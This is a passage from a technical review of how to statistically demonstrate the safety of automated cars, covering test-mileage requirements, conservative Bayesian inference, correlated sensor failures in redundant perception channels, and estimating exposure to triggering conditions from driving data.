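Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied the argument to automated cars. According to RAND, which published the report, 32,719 people died on American roads in 2013 in nearly 3 trillion miles of driving, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An automated car would have to drive 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. For injuries, with 77 reported per 100 million miles, the same formula gives about 4 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that road tests alone were impractical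 and that developers needed other methods.

These results are discouraging partly because they apply to whole systems. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 2 million, at ten encounters an hour, has a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which Butler and Finelli would class as moderate reliability. A large company could test for that rate. A fault tree therefore helps by dividing the car's failure into smaller events, and redundant channels can further loosen the requirement for each detector if they fail independently. But this advantage depends on the tree's structure being right, which tests of the separate parts do not establish.

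Demonstrating a limit of 10 FIT, the ISO 26262 hardware target for ASIL D, would take 300 million failure-free hours. A fleet of a million cars, each driven for an hour a day, would accumulate them in 300 days, but the manufacturer would have to sell the cars before it had the evidence.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

If a test would have to be impractically long without prior knowledge, engineers can draw on what they already know about the car. But they may choose a convenient prior distribution that is more optimistic than their evidence supports. Zhao, Strigini and colleagues address this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only the beliefs they can justify, then uses the prior distribution that gives the least favourable answer while remaining consistent with those beliefs.

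In their main example, the claim is that the car causes at most p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile, the human rate. The engineering goal is a hundred times lower, ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. The assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal (θ = 0.9), and makes no claim about how bad it might be otherwise. If there are no deaths in the test, the least favourable prior puts all of the 90% exactly at the goal and the remaining 10% just above the human rate, where a bad car is hardest to expose. After n miles without a death, Bayes' rule gives the confidence in the claim:

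confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives:

n ≈ ln[19 × (1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε)

For θ = 0.9, the logarithm is 0.75 and the result is 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. The table also gives results from the same formula for other levels of prior confidence, and for a detector with a target of 5 × 10⁻⁷ misses per encounter and an engineering goal of 5 × 10⁻⁹.

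| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Miles without a death | Encounters without a miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 10.4 million |
| 50% | 273 million | 5.9 million |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.5 million |
| 95% | 0 | 0 |

An assessor who starts out 95% confident that the goal is met needs no testing, while one who starts out 50% confident needs about as much as in the classical calculation. The result therefore depends on how well the choice of θ is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the confidence could come from simple safety subsystems without machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional means. That is a reasonable basis for confidence in the whole car, but a neural pedestrian detector contains no comparable subsystem. It is hard to see what would justify 90% confidence, before any large test, that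 the detector misses fewer than one pedestrian in 200 million.

The calculation also assumes that the probability of a death is the same for every mile and that miles are independent, which Zhao and colleagues describe as an approximation. No amount of testing can support a claim stricter than the engineering goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about values below it.

Zhao and colleagues warn that the least favourable prior for a 95% limit is not the least favourable one for the average failure rate. A prior chosen for the limit may therefore be optimistic for the average, so an analyst who wants an average for a fault tree has to search again for the least favourable prior.

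### When the test contains a failure

A failure affects this method much more than the classical one. In another example, Zhao and colleagues calculate how many miles a car needs to support a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ deaths per mile after one death. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, and conservative inference with θ = 0.9 requires 3.88 billion. The assessor specifies only that a good car's rate lies between the engineering goal and a floor of 10⁻¹⁵, the lowest rate considered possible. In the least favourable case, good cars are at the floor and almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that this car isn't one of them. Raising the floor to 10⁻¹² would therefore reduce the requirement to about 2.2 billion miles.

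Salako and Muhammad extend the method to software that can make two kinds of error, false positives and false negatives. The distinction doesn't affect the result if there are no failures. But suppose the log contains one false positive, and the assessor has assumed a floor only for the two error rates combined. This assumption allows that good software never produces false positives and that all its rare errors are false negatives. In that case, the software under test can't be good, so the assessor's confidence falls to zero and further testing can't restore it.

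If the log records one failure but not its type, the same assessor can regain 95% confidence after enough clean runs. Less detailed data therefore lead to a more favourable conclusion about the same software behaviour. Salako and Muhammad avoid the collapse by assuming a separate floor for each type of error. This assumption seems easy to defend for pedestrian detectors, since both missed pedestrians and false detections appear consistently in the benchmark studies they cite. Their numerical targets are illustrative and don't come from a real car.

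Using the model in a fault tree requires converting its error rates. Its false-negative probability is calculated over all the software's decisions, including those made when no pedestrian is present. If that probability is 10⁻⁶ and a pedestrian is present in 1% of decisions, the software misses the pedestrian in 1 of every 10,000 decisions made when one is present.

### New software versions

Each of these calculations applies to only one version of the software. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires that the tests behind a reliability claim use the same version as the claim, and that each version undergo some road testing. Littlewood and Strigini explain that there is no upper limit to the harm even a small fix can do if it is wrong, and the only way they saw to gain confidence in a fix was to run the software for a long time without a failure. The concern is greater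 with neural networks, because retraining a detector to improve it in low sun can change its output for any image.

Zhao and colleagues estimate how much of the evidence from an old version still applies to a new one. In their example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is at least as safe, the new version needs no further testing. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs about 19 million more miles. At 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice as many as the old version did. The requirement is so high partly because the assessor no longer directly believes that the new version meets the engineering goal, only that it is probably no worse than the old one.

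A perception team can run a new detector on recordings of old encounters and count its misses without more driving, which is not possible when testing the car as a whole. The result is valid evidence about the new version if the cameras are the same and the developers have not used the recordings to train it. But this reuses one test set, and each time the developers learn from a miss in the recordings, the team needs new encounters to replace those recordings.

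## Experiments on triggering conditions and on sensors that fail together

Recordings from ordinary traffic contain few encounters in fog or under a low sun, and hardly any in which two sensors fail at once. Engineers can create such encounters on a test track or in a simulator. To quantify a fault tree, they need these experiments to estimate a conditional error rate for each inhibit gate and to check whether multiplying the probabilities behind an AND gate is justified.

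### Varying several conditions at once

A team has to find out which conditions affect a sensor before it measures error rates under those conditions. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that partly blocks the automated car's lane. The team measures the distance at which one sensor channel detects the vehicle. The sensor experts suspect that four factors affect this distance, and they choose a low and a high value for each.

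| Factor | Low | High | Why it might matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways offset of the vehicle | 0.5 m | 1.5 m | More of the vehicle is visible |
| Angle of the vehicle | 0° | 30° | It reflects a weaker signal |
| Speed of the automated car | 8 m/s | 17 m/s | The car travels further before the sensor reports |
| Rain | 0 mm/h | 3 mm/h | Droplets weaken the signal |

The team first varies one factor at a time. It measures with all four at their low values, then raises each in turn while the other three stay low. It does 20 runs at each of the five settings, 100 in total. The results show an effect of offset and speed, but none of angle or rain.

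The team then uses a factorial design, which covers all 16 combinations of low and high values, with six runs of each for a total of 96. This time the angle matters too, and its effect depends on the speed (a statistical interaction).

Werling and colleagues simulated these data. They drew random results from a formula, so they knew the right answer in advance:

distance = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃ + random noise

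Here x₁ is the offset, x₂ the angle and x₃ the speed, each −1 when low and +1 when high. Rain has no effect. Averaged over the two offsets, and in arbitrary units, the formula gives these distances:

| | Vehicle straight | Vehicle at 30° |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 0 | 0 |
| 17 m/s | 10 | 2 |

The first design varied the angle only at low speed, where it makes no difference, so a million runs would have missed its effect at high speed just as 100 did. The first design also overstated the effect of speed, which is 10 for a straight vehicle but 6 on average over both angles. The factorial design is more precise because every run helps to estimate every effect. The first design compared 20 runs at the high value of a factor with 20 at the low value. The factorial design compares 48 with 48, which makes its confidence intervals about a third narrower.

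The example isn't evidence about any real sensor. In its formula, a faster car detects the vehicle from further away, the opposite of what the experts expected. But the point about method doesn't depend on real data. In a fault tree, an inhibit gate with the condition "vehicle at an angle" and an error rate measured at low speed would be wrong on a motorway. The tree needs the joint condition, an angled vehicle at high speed, with its own exposure and error rate.

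The number of combinations doubles with each factor, so testing every combination of ten factors would take 1,024 runs. Engineers then test only a selection, assuming that most interactions among three or more factors are negligible. That assumption may be reasonable for the average detection distance, but it is less safe for rare hazards. The Highway Chauffeur's fog-and-tunnel scenario needed three conditions at once, and an experiment designed on that assumption can't discover such combinations.

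These experiments also measure detection distances rather than counting misses. The example assumes that the car brakes at 7 m/s², so it stops in 4.6 metres from 8 m/s and in 20.6 metres from 17 m/s. Ignoring delays, a detection at 15 metres is in time at the lower speed but too late at the higher one, where it counts as a misdetection. Measuring distance provides information from every run, whereas 96 runs of a detector that misses one vehicle in 1,000 would probably contain no misses.

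To estimate the miss rate, the team re-enacts the scenario 1,000 times, drawing offsets, angles and speeds at random in the proportions that a customer fleet encountered. The result is an average over that mix. The team keeps a weak factor in the model if it affects several channels, since a small effect on each can still matter when the channels fail together.

### Conditions found in driving data

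An experiment can only vary conditions that somebody has listed. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, a doctoral thesis supported by Bosch, Adee (2023) searched driving data for conditions that the experts had left out. The test car had four lidars on its roof and a neural network that detected other cars, and it drove mostly on European motorways. One passage of the thesis gives the size of the data as roughly 20,000 labelled instances, and another gives it as about 200,000. Adee counted a labelled car as missed if the network had no detection at nearly the same position.

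Two lidar experts and two safety researchers first drew up a model of suspected causes. In the model, the detector could miss a car because of occlusion, reflections or truncation (the car being partly outside the sensor's field of view). Weather affected detection through the road surface and the light. Adee then divided the area around the car into cells of 20 by 10 metres and calculated a miss rate for each cell and condition. The detector missed largely hidden cars far more often than fully visible ones. The miss rate was only slightly higher in rain than in sunshine, which Adee attributes to the rain in the data being light. An analyst who used that figure at a fault tree gate labelled "rain" would have no evidence that it applies to heavy rain.

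To find new conditions, Adee fitted the model to 80% of the data and searched the other 20% for scenes with more improbable outcomes than chance should produce. The experts reviewed these scenes. For missed cars, they attributed 29 scenes to chance and saw a possible new condition in 33. They named traffic density and vehicle dimensions 20 times each, and label errors eight times. Adee then added three candidates labelled in the data to the model, one at a time, and checked whether the number of improbable scenes fell.

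| Candidate | Change in improbable scenes | Experts' conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic density | −24.5% | Accepted |
| Motorway or urban road | −4.2% | Inconclusive |
| Car parked, stopped or moving | +29.0% | Rejected |

The effect of road type remained unclear because 199,645 data points came from motorways and only 863 from urban roads. Traffic density is a useful finding because a team focused on weather and light could easily overlook it, though the evidence for it is moderate. Fewer improbable scenes mean that the model predicts misses better, but Adee acknowledges that the real cause could be something else that accompanies dense traffic. Training and test data also came from the same places and times, which makes the results look better than they would on new roads.

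Dense traffic affected both how often cars were hidden and how often the detector missed them. Adee therefore recalculated the effect of occlusion for a fixed mix of traffic. In one cell, roughly 50 to 70 metres from the car, this raised the miss rate for largely hidden cars from 0.79 to 0.95. Adee warns that a team with a miss-rate limit of 0.8 might have wrongly accepted the original figure.

For a fault tree, though, the first figure is usually the right one. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the detector misses 98% of hidden cars in light traffic and 75% in dense traffic, and that dense traffic makes up 13% of the data but contains 83% of the hidden cars.

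- Hidden cars as they occur on the road: 0.17 × 0.98 + 0.83 × 0.75 ≈ 0.79
- Hidden cars if they were spread evenly over all traffic: 0.87 × 0.98 + 0.13 × 0.75 ≈ 0.95

An inhibit gate multiplies the error rate by how often cars are hidden, so the rate to use is the one among hidden cars that the vehicle actually meets. The corrected figure isolates the effect of occlusion, which helps a team decide what to fix or predict what happens on roads with different traffic. Neither figure is a misdetection rate per encounter, because many cars at that distance are off to one side and some will come into view long before they matter.

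In *Systematic Approach Towards Safety of the Intended Functionality*, a thesis written at Volkswagen, Zhu (2025) focuses on finding and describing triggering conditions rather than measuring error rates. Zhu distinguishes between the presence or absence of something in the environment, its behaviour, and interactions between several factors. In a series of workshops, experts identified which manoeuvres would be hazardous in a given driving scenario, then asked what could provoke them.

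Zhu also developed software that reconstructs scenes from urban test drives in which the automated system disengaged. The software starts from the test car's list of detected objects, which omits any pedestrian the car failed to detect, so it also has to correct misses and false detections. It doesn't reconstruct scenes in which a miss didn't lead to a disengagement. Engineers can insert the conditions from both sources into simulated test scenarios, as Zhu does in a case study. This work identifies conditions for the gates of a fault tree, but the error rates have to come from elsewhere.

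### Three sensors and a vote

Werling and colleagues also give an example of redundancy, in which a car has a camera, a lidar and a radar and brakes if at least two of them detect a pedestrian. A single false detection then can't make the car brake, and a single miss can't prevent it from braking. The fault tree has three minimal cut sets, one for each pair of sensor channels.

The channels have the same test results as in the earlier example, zero, one and two misses in 1,000 encounters, and so mean miss probabilities of about 1, 2 and 3 × 10⁻³. If the channels fail independently, the pairs contribute:

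- first and second channel: 2 × 10⁻⁶
- first and third channel: 3 × 10⁻⁶
- second and third channel: 6 × 10⁻⁶
- total: 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The exact formula also subtracts twice the product of all three probabilities, which is negligible here. Redundancy seems to make the test a hundred times shorter, since a team that tested only the complete system would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure to reach the same estimate, or about 270,000 for a 95% upper limit that low.

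A condition that is present in one encounter in 10,000 and makes two channels fail together adds 10⁻⁴ to the total, raising it to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, ten times the original figure. There is a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 test encounters includes this condition, in which case the test results can't reveal it.

The counts for the separate channels also don't show whether two channels missed the same pedestrian, which matters most. If the second channel's only miss had happened in the same encounter as one of the third channel's two, the system would have failed once in 1,000 encounters. Its estimated failure probability would be 2 × 10⁻³, about 180 times the 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ calculated by assuming independence, although each channel would have the same number of misses. If no two channels missed the same pedestrian, the direct estimate for the system is still 10⁻³, and the further reduction to 1.1 ×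 10⁻⁵ comes from the independence assumption.

Werling and colleagues assume that the three sensors fail independently only for a first analysis, because the sensors work on different physical principles. Elsewhere they give reasons to doubt this assumption. Radar and lidar can both struggle to tell a stationary object from its background. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and lengthens the distance the car needs to stop, so a single cause can affect both perception and braking. They conclude that using different sensors reduces the influence of common causes but can't eliminate it.

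Estimating miss rates separately for stationary and moving objects removes some of the dependence between sensors. In an invented example, 10% of objects are stationary, and radar and lidar each miss 1% of these and none of the moving ones. Each sensor then misses one object in 1,000 overall, and multiplying the two averages gives a joint miss probability of 10⁻⁶. But if the sensors fail independently on stationary objects, the correct probability is 0.1 × 10⁻² × 10⁻², or 10⁻⁵. The first result is ten times too low, although the type of object is the only source of dependence. A fault tree with a separate branch for stationary objects gives the correct result, but only if the analyst has identified the distinction.

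### Measured correlation between networks

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?*, measured how often neural networks make errors on the same images. If two channels each fail with a small probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then:

P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρ × p

A correlation of 0 means that the failures are independent, and 1 means that the channels always fail together. For two channels that each miss one object in 1,000, the formula gives:

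| Correlation | Both channels miss | Improvement over one channel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 91 times |
| 0.25 | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 times |
| 0.6 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.7 times |

Even a correlation of 0.01, too weak to see on a scatter plot, removes most of the benefit. It also increases the amount of test data needed. In the most favourable case that Gottschalk and colleagues consider, a team that tests the system as a whole needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames to show that a car's perception is sufficiently safer than a human driver. With two independent channels the team would need only 52 million, but with a correlation of 0.01 between the channels it would need 37 billion.

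Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and small photographs. The correlation between the two networks' errors ranged from 0.57 to 0.74. Separate training data lowered it from about 0.71 to 0.58 for letters and from 0.74 to 0.65 for photographs, while different architectures or starting weights barely changed it. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki had recommended two pedestrian recognisers with different models and training sets, and BMW's framework calls for separate training data for each sensor channel. Gottschalk's results suggest that such measures help but can leave most of the correlation in place.

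Training the networks with a strong penalty for shared errors pushed the correlation on letters below 0.3, but reduced average accuracy from over 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty left a correlation of around 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

The gap between theory and measurement is easier to see with five networks. Each misread about 9% of the letters, and about 4% of the letters were misread by all five. If their errors had been independent, all five would have misread the same letter about six times in a million.

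Giving the networks different inputs lowered the correlation more. In another experiment, five networks classified three-dimensional digits from five different angles, and the average correlation fell to about 0.25. All five were wrong on roughly 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their errors had been independent. Of the experiments, this one is the most similar to a car with several sensors, but there are still large differences. Five views of a digit are much more alike than a camera image and a radar echo, while fog or a dark object low on the road could affect several of a car's sensors in ways that have no equivalent in the digits.

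The networks' error rates were also high by the standards of car safety, from about 9% for letters to 34% for some of the photograph classifiers. The correlation might be different for detectors that miss one pedestrian in 1,000. It could be higher if the remaining errors are on pedestrians that are hard for any sensor to detect, or lower if each detector has its own weaknesses. An analyst therefore shouldn't copy 0.25 or 0.6 into a car's fault tree, but the results make it hard to defend a correlation of zero as the default.

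A team could try to measure the correlation for its own sensors, but Gottschalk and colleagues show that this takes about as much data as testing the pair directly, which redundancy was supposed to avoid. For two channels with a miss rate of 10⁻³ each, a claim that both fail in only about one encounter in a million requires a correlation of no more than about 10⁻³. Demonstrating that takes around 3 million encounters, because the relevant evidence is joint failures, which are as rare as failures of the whole system.

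Staged tests can partly help when engineers suspect that a particular condition makes sensors fail together. If dense fog occurs in one encounter in 10,000 and is allowed to add at most 10⁻⁶ to the system's failure probability, two channels must fail together in no more than 1% of foggy encounters. About 300 staged encounters in fog without a joint failure would support that limit with 95% confidence. The team has to record all the channels in the same encounters and count joint failures, rather than test each sensor on a separate day.

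### From the test site to the road

Those 300 encounters are evidence about driving on the road only if the fog, pedestrians and surroundings resemble those the car will meet there. On a track, the pedestrian is usually a dummy in front of the same few backgrounds. Werling and colleagues' test teams can't control the weather, so they choose the date and site to suit the experiment, and 300 runs on one foggy morning provide far less information than 300 runs in separate fogs. Some combinations of conditions are impractical to test, such as rain in a tunnel, and others are too dangerous for the people running the test. Track tests also can't measure how often fog occurs in traffic. BMW's customer cars can supply such frequencies, but they carry an older generation of sensors, so their data can't show how well the new ones perform.

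Simulation lets a team run tests without waiting for the right weather or putting anyone in danger, but a simulator reproduces only the effects its developers have modelled. If the simulated radar and lidar each fail at random, with no shared cause in the code, their failures will look independent however many encounters the team runs. Gottschalk and colleagues consider synthetic images promising for testing, especially when another network makes them more realistic, but they list remaining gaps, including the limited number of objects and variety of environments in the simulated world.

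Engineers can also add artificial fog, glare or darkness to real camera images. This gives them a second image that differs from the first in only one condition, which Czarnecki and Kuwajima thought might be impossible to obtain. If the detector finds a pedestrian in the original but misses them in the altered version, the alteration caused the miss. Whether real fog would have the same effect depends on how realistic the imitation is. A darkened daytime photograph has no headlights, wet reflections or people in winter coats. Altering the camera images also leaves the lidar and radar recordings unchanged, so the test can't show whether those sensors would have missed the pedestrian too.

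## Estimating from driving data how often triggering conditions occur

Track tests can supply the detector's error rate for an inhibit gate, but not the exposure. If the exposure estimate is ten times too low, the gate's result will also be ten times too low, however carefully the team measured the error rate.

### Exposure classes

Car companies already rate exposure under ISO 26262, on a scale from E0 to E4. According to Kugler Maag, a consultancy, engineers rate it by frequency when a fault matters only once a particular situation arises, such as a dead airbag that nobody notices until a crash. They rate it by duration when a fault has an immediate effect. For headlights that fail at night, they estimate the share of the car's operating time spent in the dark. They often assume that a passenger car operates for 400 hours a year.

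A triggering condition can occur often but take up little driving time. A commuter who drives through a short tunnel on every trip enters it hundreds of times a year but may spend less than 1% of driving time inside. In a fault tree, the number of entries applies to a camera blinded at the entrance, and the share of driving time applies to a sensor that works badly throughout the tunnel.

De Gelder, Elrofai and colleagues explain in *Risk Quantification for Automated Driving Systems in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2021) that one step on the scale corresponds to roughly a factor of ten. That is precise enough to assign an ASIL but too coarse for a quantified tree. A class might run from 1% to 10% of driving time, or from 4 to 40 hours a year. If one cut set contains two such conditions, the result is uncertain by a factor of 100, which is the width of a risk class in the method of Kramer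 and colleagues.

The ratings are also subjective, and de Gelder and colleagues cite an experiment by Khastgir and others (2017) that found them unreliable. The draft of ISO 21448 that they reviewed expresses exposure as a probability but gives no method for estimating it. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) likewise reports that the standard gives no occurrence probabilities for hazardous scenarios and only suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk.

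In *Conceptual Approaches to Identify the Hazardous Scenarios in Safety Analysis*, Khatun, Wagner and colleagues propose using a neural network to assign the exposure class from accident data, but they present no results. Accident data alone would be a poor basis for this, because calculating a rate for a condition such as fog also requires the hours that people drove in it without crashing.

### Where the data come from

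In naturalistic driving studies, researchers equip volunteers' own cars with cameras and other sensors. One such study, SHRP 2, followed more than 3,000 drivers in six American states between 2010 and 2013. These studies record driving in whatever weather the volunteers drove in, but only on trips they chose to make.

Filming from drones avoids the problem of selecting drivers. For the highD data set, researchers filmed about 110,000 vehicles on German motorways in 16.5 hours of video. But the camera covered only about 420 metres of road at a time, and they filmed in daylight and good weather. An analyst can use highD to count cut-ins, but not to estimate exposure to fog or darkness.

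Weather services have decades of records, but these measure how often a condition occurs in clock time, not in driving time. Suppose a station reports fog in 2% of all hours, always between four and eight in the morning. Fog is present in 12% of those hours. If 10% of driving takes place in them, the exposure is 1.2% of driving time, and if 25% does, it is 3%. Exposure to low sun is easier to estimate because the sun's position relative to the road can be calculated from the date, the time and the road's direction, so the analyst only has to add cloud cover and traffic.

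*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) adds crash data and road maintenance reports to the possible sources. It also notes that each triggering condition first needs a unit, boundary values and a way of measuring it. For example, exposure to heavy rain can't be estimated until someone decides how many millimetres per hour count as heavy.

Manufacturers could collect far more data from their customers' cars. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, argue that isolated roadside observation is unlikely to be representative. Storage, bandwidth and data protection limit what a car can send. The Mercedes-Benz team would therefore compress each drive into a sequence of actions, such as a lane change followed by braking, and fit a short formula to each action. From these sequences and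 formulas, the manufacturer would derive how often scenarios occur and how their parameters are related. The paper describes a plan and gives no measured rates. It covers how road users move, not weather or light.

### Measuring exposure and simulating the rest

De Gelder and colleagues measured rates on a small scale. Twenty experienced drivers each drove the same 50-kilometre route six times in one car, which produced 63 hours of data. Software tagged the surrounding vehicles with labels such as "braking" or "changing lane" and searched for combinations of these labels. For example, a vehicle that changes lane and so becomes the one directly ahead is a cut-in. Exposure is the number of matches divided by the hours of data.

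| Scenario category | Found in 63 hours | Exposure per hour | Injuries per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead brakes | 1,300 | 20.6 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Another vehicle cuts in | 297 | 4.71 | 1.75 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Car approaches a slower vehicle | 291 | 4.62 | 7.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The last column counts moderate or worse injuries in simulations of an adaptive cruise control with a human driver as backup. Replaying the recorded scenarios would have produced few or no crashes, so the team used kernel density estimation to estimate the distribution of speeds, gaps and decelerations, and drew new scenarios from it. This technique places a small bell curve around each recorded scenario and adds up the curves, so the team did not have to assume a shape for the overall distribution. After 10,000 runs per category, the team used importance sampling, drawing further scenarios from around the 200 most critical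 ones and weighting the results to correct for that selection.

When the vehicle ahead braked, the simulated car caused about one injury per 175,000 hours. Without the driver as backup, the injury rate would be about forty times higher. The driver hardly helped when another vehicle cut in. The estimate for slower vehicles is very uncertain, with a standard error almost as large as the estimate. All three results assume the controller knows the true gap and speed, so they don't account for misdetections.

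The exposures are given to three significant figures but are less certain than that. If cut-ins occurred independently at a constant rate, the number per hour would follow a Poisson distribution, and the 297 cut-ins would determine the rate to within about 11%. A statistical test ruled out that distribution for all three categories. De Gelder and colleagues suspect that the rate depends on the road, the driver and the time of day. Their 63 hours of data come from 120 trips along one route, in daylight and good weather.

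De Gelder and colleagues criticise Kramer and colleagues' PEGASUS method for providing no way to estimate the exposures and error rates in its formula. This criticism is largely fair, but *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) makes almost the same objection to de Gelder's own study, which simulated two triggering conditions without considering how often they occur.

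One condition was weak braking, as on a slippery road, which made the risk from a braking vehicle ahead about 50 times higher. If roads are slippery for 1% of driving time, regardless of traffic, the overall risk in this category rises by about half, and if they are slippery for 10% of the time, it becomes almost six times as high. Those two percentages could fall in the same exposure class. De Gelder and colleagues acknowledge the gap and add that multiplying by the exposure is justified only if the condition is independent of the scenario, which they consider hard to show.

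### Estimating joint exposure

ISO 21448 requires engineers to account for that dependence, according to Reichenbächer and colleagues. The simplest way is to count how often the conditions occur together. Suppose a fleet records 10,000 hours, of which 100 are foggy and 2,000 are dark. If fog and darkness were independent, about 20 hours would be both. If the fleet recorded 50 such hours, the team can use that figure without assuming anything about how fog and darkness are related.

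Counting gives imprecise estimates when the combination of conditions is rare. Suppose the data include 50 hours of driving in foggy darkness, and a pedestrian gets in the car's way once every 50 hours on average in those conditions. The team would expect to see one such encounter. If it does see one, it can conclude only that the true average is probably between 0.03 and 5.6 encounters per 50 hours.

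A Bayesian network divides the problem into parts for which there are more data. An analyst might estimate how often darkness comes with fog and how often pedestrians step into the road in the dark, then combine the two. *Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) fits a network of this kind to real driving data. The method needs less data because it assumes that, in the dark, fog doesn't affect how often pedestrians step into the road. If fog does affect this, leaving out the link is the same mistake as multiplying the probabilities of dependent events at an AND gate as if they were independent.

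Analysts can model quantities such as rain intensity and speed together using copulas, functions that join separate distributions into a joint one. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* lists a paper by Lotto, Nagler and Radic (2022) that applies them to validating automated driving. Two copulas can fit everyday data about equally well but give very different estimates of how often two extremes coincide, which are the estimates required for the fault tree.

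### Conditions absent from the recordings

Suppose no car in those 10,000 hours encountered a lorry lying on its side across the road. The rule for tests without a miss gives a 95% upper limit on the rate of 3/10,000, or 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. If the detector never recognises such a lorry, the analyst has to allow for up to 300,000 FIT. If staged tests show that it misses at most 1% of them, the figure falls to 3,000 FIT.

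If a team lists 1,000 such rare conditions before looking at the data and none of them occurred, the limit of 3 × 10⁻⁴ per hour applies to their combined rate. The team should not add up 1,000 separate limits, which would give 0.3 per hour.

That shortcut doesn't apply to the total rate of everything missing from the recordings, because the recordings themselves determine what counts as missing. That total can be much higher than 3 × 10⁻⁴.

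The statistician I. J. Good published an estimate for this remainder in 1953, based on an idea of Alan Turing's. Suppose the fleet logs 2,000 unusual events in its 10,000 hours. Analysts sort them into kinds and find 60 kinds that occurred exactly once. The probability that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is then about

kinds seen once / all events = 60 / 2,000 = 3%

Each event in the log is new compared with the other 1,999 only if it is the sole example of its kind. This is true of 60 of the 2,000 events, or 3%. At 0.2 unusual events an hour, the car therefore meets a new kind of event 6 × 10⁻³ times an hour, or about once in 170 hours.

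This estimate gives an analyst some data for the basic event "unknown triggering condition". Adee argues that analysts can never completely disregard this kind of ignorance for cars in open traffic. But the estimate covers only exposure. Nobody can measure the conditional error rate for conditions that nobody has seen, and to keep this branch below 10⁻⁷ per hour, the car would have to handle all but one in 60,000 of them correctly.

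The estimate also depends on how finely analysts classify triggering conditions. If they group all animals under "animal on the road", the first kangaroo does not add a new category, whereas a separate category for each species produces many more categories seen only once. Ideally, each category would contain events that the detector handles alike, but this is difficult to establish. Repeated reports also distort the count. If five cars report the same fallen wardrobe, a single event looks like a familiar kind of obstacle.

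*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to conditions that appear in the data too rarely to support a claim of reliability. In the example, if 25 kinds occurred exactly twice, the kinds seen once will make up about 2 × 25 / 2,000, or 2.5%, of future unusual events. Adding the 3% that will be of new kinds gives a total of about 5.5% for kinds with at most one example in the log. The paper applies the method to sensing devices, not cars.

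### Extrapolating to extremes

Some missing conditions differ from recorded ones only in degree. A fleet may have driven through plenty of rain, but never at 50 millimetres per hour. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, describes fitting a model to the tail of a distribution to judge whether a driver assistance system is robust against its remaining insufficiencies. Extreme value theory supplies a formula for the part of the tail above a high threshold u:

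P(X > x) = P(X > u) × (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale, and ξ describes how slowly the tail thins out. In an invented example, rain exceeds 10 millimetres per hour for 1% of driving time, and σ is 5.

| ξ | Shape of the tail | Share of driving time above 50 mm/h |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | Ends at 60 mm/h | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0 | Exponential | 3.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.2 | Heavy | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ |

With data from 100 independent downpours, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. An estimate of 0.05 would therefore be compatible with all three rows, which differ by a factor of more than 80,000. The formula assumes that the extreme arises in the same way as the milder cases. It does not apply to conditions that have no scale of severity, such as a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

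Simulation makes it easier to study rare dangerous events. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues, in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, developed a way to calculate the probability of such events in a simulator without waiting for them to happen by chance. That probability applies to the mix of traffic and weather programmed into the simulator, so exposure to those conditions must still be estimated from real driving data.

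### Other drivers, other sensors, other cities

Exposure depends on the driver as well as the road. People postpone trips when it is foggy or icy, while a robotaxi may run all night in any weather its operator permits. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* objects to treating exposure as independent of the driving system. For instance, an automated car that leaves a long gap on a motorway may encounter more than the 4.71 cut-ins per hour that de Gelder's drivers experienced.

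Analysts can correct for some differences between the recorded driving and the driving a car is expected to do by estimating a separate rate for each condition, such as road type, and weighting it by the share of time the car will spend in that condition. Suppose cut-ins occur 8 times an hour on motorways and 1.4 times an hour elsewhere. A recording split equally between the two would average 4.7 cut-ins an hour, but a car that spends 90% of its time on motorways would experience about 7.3.

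Old sensors in the recording fleet cause an error that is harder to correct, because the count of encounters leaves out any pedestrian the car failed to detect. If the fleet's cameras miss 10% of pedestrians in clear weather and 80% in fog, the count will be nearly right for clear weather but only a fifth of the true number for fog, where the team needs it most.

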